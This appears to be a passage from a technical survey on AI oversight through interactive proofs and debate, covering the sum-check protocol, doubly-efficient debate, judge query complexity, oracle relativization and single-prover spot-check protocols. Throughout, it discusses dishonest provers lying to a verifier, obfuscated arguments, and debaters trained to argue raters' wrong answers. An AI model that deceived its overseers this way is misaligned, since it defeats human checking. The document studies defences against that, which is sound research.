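The verifier asks the prover to add up the values for q = 0 and q = 1 and leave p as an unknown. The correct result is p + 1. Its values at p = 0 and p = 1 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the dishonest prover has to send something else, such as 2p + 1. The verifier picks a random value of p from 0 to 100, say 7, and does all arithmetic modulo 101. The prover's formula gives 15, but the verifier puts p = 7 into the original expression and finds that the true sum is 8. Two different linear formulas agree for at most one of the 101 values, so the verifier almost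 always catches the lie.

With n guests there are 2^n possible lists, but the exchange takes only n rounds, and the verifier evaluates the original expression once, at the end. Shamir's proof extends the method from counting to all of PSPACE. The method requires an expression that has a value at p = 7, which doesn't correspond to any guest list.

### Proofs and arguments in cryptography

Cryptographers call a protocol an *argument* if it is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, and a *proof* if it is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Accepting the weaker security of an argument can leave the verifier with much less work.

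Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol is the standard example. The prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof and sends the verifier only its *hash*, a short fingerprint of the text. The verifier then names a few random positions, and the prover reveals the bits there along with data showing that they match the hash. The hash keeps the prover from changing the text after seeing the positions, because nobody knows a fast way to find two texts with the same hash. Such pairs do exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, so a prover with unlimited time could find a text to suit each question.

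So the same messages are good evidence if the prover has realistic computing power, but worthless if its power is unlimited. Kirchner and colleagues similarly required soundness only against models of one family, though cryptographers can state their limit on the prover as a bound on running time.

### Two provers and one path

In debate, a second prover opposes the first. Irving and colleagues illustrate the effect with prime counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to split each disputed count between two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half to dispute next:

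| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests one number. Since 15 = 3 × 5, Alice loses. The judge has looked at only one of the full tree's sixteen leaves. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had given the true counts throughout, every path would have ended in a true claim, and Bob could not have won.

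Checking one path can replace checking the whole tree because Bob wants to find the false branch and knows where it is. If he cannot tell which half contains the error, the argument is obfuscated and he may choose the other half.

Irving and colleagues relate the problems a debate can decide to the number of statements the debaters make. A polynomial-time judge who hears no statements can settle only problems in P, and one statement from one debater extends this to NP. Each further statement in reply adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, they prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the best play by both sides leads to the right answer.

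The judge must let the debate finish before deciding. For example, when asked where someone should go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and a debater who abandons an earlier answer, such as by switching to Hawaii, loses.

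The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when people judge the debate.

### An honest debater with limited time

To win the prime-counting debate, the honest debater must know how many primes lie in ranges that may be very large. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real system has limited computing power, so it could lose even when its answer is correct.

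In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the verifier does far less work than either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use a simple protocol for computations that consult human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the computation, including the answer she expects from a person wherever the computation calls for one. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong. The verifier reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, but the number of questions to people doesn't grow with T.

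People often disagree, so a second protocol treats each human answer as random. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine improves students' learning, and the instructions say to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice estimates that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in one study. The debate needs a definite answer to continue, so each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, which prevents either from biasing the result. They add the numbers, keep only the fractional part, and treat the study as flawed if it is at most 3/4. If Bob disputes Alice's estimate, the verifier asks real raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

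Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every human probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements is then proportional to K², however long the computation is. But for K = 1, the published protocol's figures imply about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. A more careful proof could probably reduce this a great deal, and the result is better read as a statement about how the number of judgements grows than as an estimate of how many are needed.

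Debate can also replace a long reading with a short check only if the models can write out their reasoning in a form that people could have verified by reading all of it, however long that took. It doesn't help when the human-verifiable transcript of a computation would be too long to write out, as may happen with a model's learned shortcuts. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power would extend the method to such cases, but it would also bring back obfuscated arguments.

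The honest debater must also predict human answers accurately at every step, because people answer questions only about the step in dispute. After training, the two models still debate, but without human answers, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to always decide correctly when the honest side plays well. The debate itself can be much longer.

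Suppose an ordinary computation settles the question using a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her result or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

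The same trick applies to the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would need a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the questions a judge can decide in a debate by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed text of advice for each input length. The judge therefore needs to read very little to decide any question that debate can decide efficiently.

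The judge can't do much better than this. Even if each bit determines where the judge looks next, a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ places to look across all possible debates. An answer that depends on all n bits of the input therefore requires reading at least log₂ n bits, and choosing positions at random saves at most a few of them.

For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the paper's theorem shows that the judge needs to read at most about 43 bits if checking the debate takes n² gates, and about 63 if it takes n³. The paper concludes that about 20 queries are enough whatever the problem, but 20 is the minimum for an answer that depends on the whole input, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that so few will do. The bounds are still small, but nearly all the bits are used to locate a gate, and only three concern the disputed step. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited power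 and steps as simple as a logic gate, whereas a person asked whether a paragraph is fair has to read the paragraph. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions to people would change the count, and whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

### When a computation consults an oracle

Since IP = PSPACE, one prover can establish as much as two debaters, but the two settings differ when a computation depends on human judgement. Theorists represent such judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the parties can query but not inspect. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when the prover, the verifier and the computation can all query the same oracle, whichever oracle that is.

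Neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativizes. The guest-list example shows the difficulty. The verifier caught the lie by evaluating p + q − pq at p = 7. If the computation instead asks a person whether a contract clause is acceptable, there is no expression to evaluate. The person can answer questions about actual clauses but cannot say what the answer would be at p = 7.

Debate still works after this change because it doesn't depend on how the oracle produces its answers. Each path through a debate ends at a single step, and if that step is a question to a person, the judge can ask it. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

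Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, study computations that consult a random oracle, whose answers follow no pattern. They prove that no protocol with a single prover lets a verifier check every such computation with much less work than running it. This holds even if the verifier can ask the prover questions, and even if the protocol has to be sound only against provers with limited computing power.

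Chen and colleagues explain the reason. Suppose a computation takes the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. A prover can reverse the result by falsifying any one answer, and a verifier who checks 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An opposing debater who knows the true answers would point to the false one, which a lone prover has no reason to do.

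The barrier depends on the kind of oracle. Barbara and colleagues note that for some other oracles, researchers have constructed short arguments that relativize. Like those oracles, human judgement isn't random, so the question is what structure in it a protocol could use.

### Replacing the second debater

Debate requires two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, and they give single-prover protocols for two situations in which the barrier disappears.

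The first is a robust computation, whose output stays the same when at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover records every question and answer, sends a hash of the record, and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε random entries for the prover to reveal and checks their answers against the oracle's. If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, whether the record contains ten thousand or a million. A record with more than 1% false answers passes at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the check lowers that chance. A record with fewer false answers may pass, but those answers can't change the result.

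Later questions may depend on earlier answers, which makes proofs that are sound against unlimited provers harder to construct. A prover could keep several slightly different versions of an early answer sheet and use whichever suits the next check. Chen and colleagues have the prover send a checksum of each stage's answers at the start, so only one nearby version can fit. The table gives the number of questions to the oracle in each protocol, leaving out smaller factors:

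| What the protocol assumes | Provers it is sound against | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation with d stages of dependent questions | All | Proportional to d/ε |
| Robust computation | Polynomial-time only | Proportional to 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time only | 1 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against people's occasional mistakes but does much less against a prover. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 1,000 of its clauses are, and five people judge each clause. To hide one bad clause, a prover has to falsify at most three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%. With one person per clause, it would have to falsify one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%. Repetition therefore lowers the share of answers the prover has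 to falsify, which makes spot checks less likely to find a false one. Robustness has to come from the way the conclusion depends on the answers, and Chen and colleagues say that identifying which tasks are robust in this way is an open problem.

The second situation is a *low-degree oracle*, whose answer to question x is a polynomial in x, an expression built from powers of x. Suppose the oracle answers x with x², modulo 101, and a computation queries the oracle at 3, 5 and 7. The prover describes these questions by the formula 2i + 1, for i = 1, 2 and 3, and the answers by another formula, which should be (2i + 1)². If the prover changes the answer for 5 from 25 to 26, the simplest formula that fits its answers is (2i + 1)² − (i − 1)(i − 3).

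The verifier makes the prover commit to both formulas and then picks a random value of i, say 10. The question formula gives 21, and the prover's answer formula gives 75. The oracle's answer to question 21 is 37, so the verifier rejects. The true and false answer formulas agree at only two of the 101 possible values of i, 1 and 3, so a single query almost always catches the false answer. As in the encodings behind the PCP theorem, changing one answer changes the values at nearly every point the verifier might check.

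However, the computation never queried the oracle about 21. The protocol works only if the oracle can answer for every number in the system, including those that correspond to no real question. These extra answers can be calculated for any database, so the method could suit claims about a large collection of documents, but a person can't extend their own judgement this way. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple model could learn.

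Both methods also assume that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where people do not know how to do the task at all, which matters most for overseeing more capable systems. They have not yet tested the protocols in practice.

### Legibility as a property of a protocol

The product 83 × 97 = 8051 proves that 8051 is composite no matter who wrote it down or when. But the strength of the messages in an interactive proof as evidence depends on how they were produced. A list of correct answers about renamed networks is strong evidence if the verifier hid the coin from the prover, and no evidence if the prover saw it. Similarly, we can infer almost nothing about how many primes there are up to 16 from the fact that 15 is not prime. This fact refutes Alice's count only because her earlier answers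 committed her to 15 being prime.

For claims checked in this way, any definition of legibility has to apply to the *protocol*, and not only to the text. The protocol sets who speaks, what each party can see and what the prover must fix before the verifier chooses a question. Completeness and soundness are properties of those rules together with a class of provers. Hammond and Adam-Day go further and treat validity as a property of the verifier, because soundness must hold against any prover. In their work the verifier learns its strategy from examples, so its validity also has to be tested rather than proved.

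An auditor who reviews an AI system's work later can recheck a written proof from the file. To rely on an old debate, the auditor also has to know whether the opponent was able and motivated to object, because a transcript with no objections looks the same whether the opponent found no error or never looked. The auditor also has to know whether either model had seen information that the rules were meant to hide.

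### When human judgement defines the answer

Doubly-efficient debate defines a correct answer partly by human judgement. In the contract example, a passage is acceptable if people judge it to be. The theorems guarantee that a short debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by examining everything, but not that this conclusion is right.

The version with random answers allows for disagreement, which is different from error. If 90% of raters misread a clause, then 90% is the correct estimate in the model, and a debater who gives it wins. Models that allow for mistakes need a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the judge:

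| Model | What makes the answer correct | Mistakes it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The computation's result, given people's answers | None, though answers may vary |
| Chen and colleagues' robust computation | The same | A small share of changed answers |
| Zhang and colleagues' fallible reviewer | A fact independent of the reviewer | Each check may go wrong with limited probability |

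Defining correctness by human judgement is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a summary is polite, which may depend only on what people think of the summary. But whether a bridge will hold does not depend on what people think, so a debate about it can at best show what engineers would conclude from the evidence.

Robustness gives some protection against human mistakes as well as dishonest provers, but both kinds of error count toward the same limit. If a computation tolerates 2% wrong answers and people misjudge 1.5% of the questions, the result is reliable only if the prover falsifies no more than another 0.5%. The verifier then has to detect a rate of lying four times lower than if people made no mistakes, which takes about four times as many questions. The 1.5% must also hold for the questions that actually come up, and a prover that can propose its own plan may choose one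 that raises the questions people get wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list as an open problem whether debate could still work if the human oracle were wrong about some limited set of questions, or about a random selection of them. Their existing protocols give debaters no incentive to correct such mistakes. Training rewards each debater for predicting what raters will say, so on a question that most raters get wrong, a debater who knows the truth does better by arguing for the raters' wrong answer.
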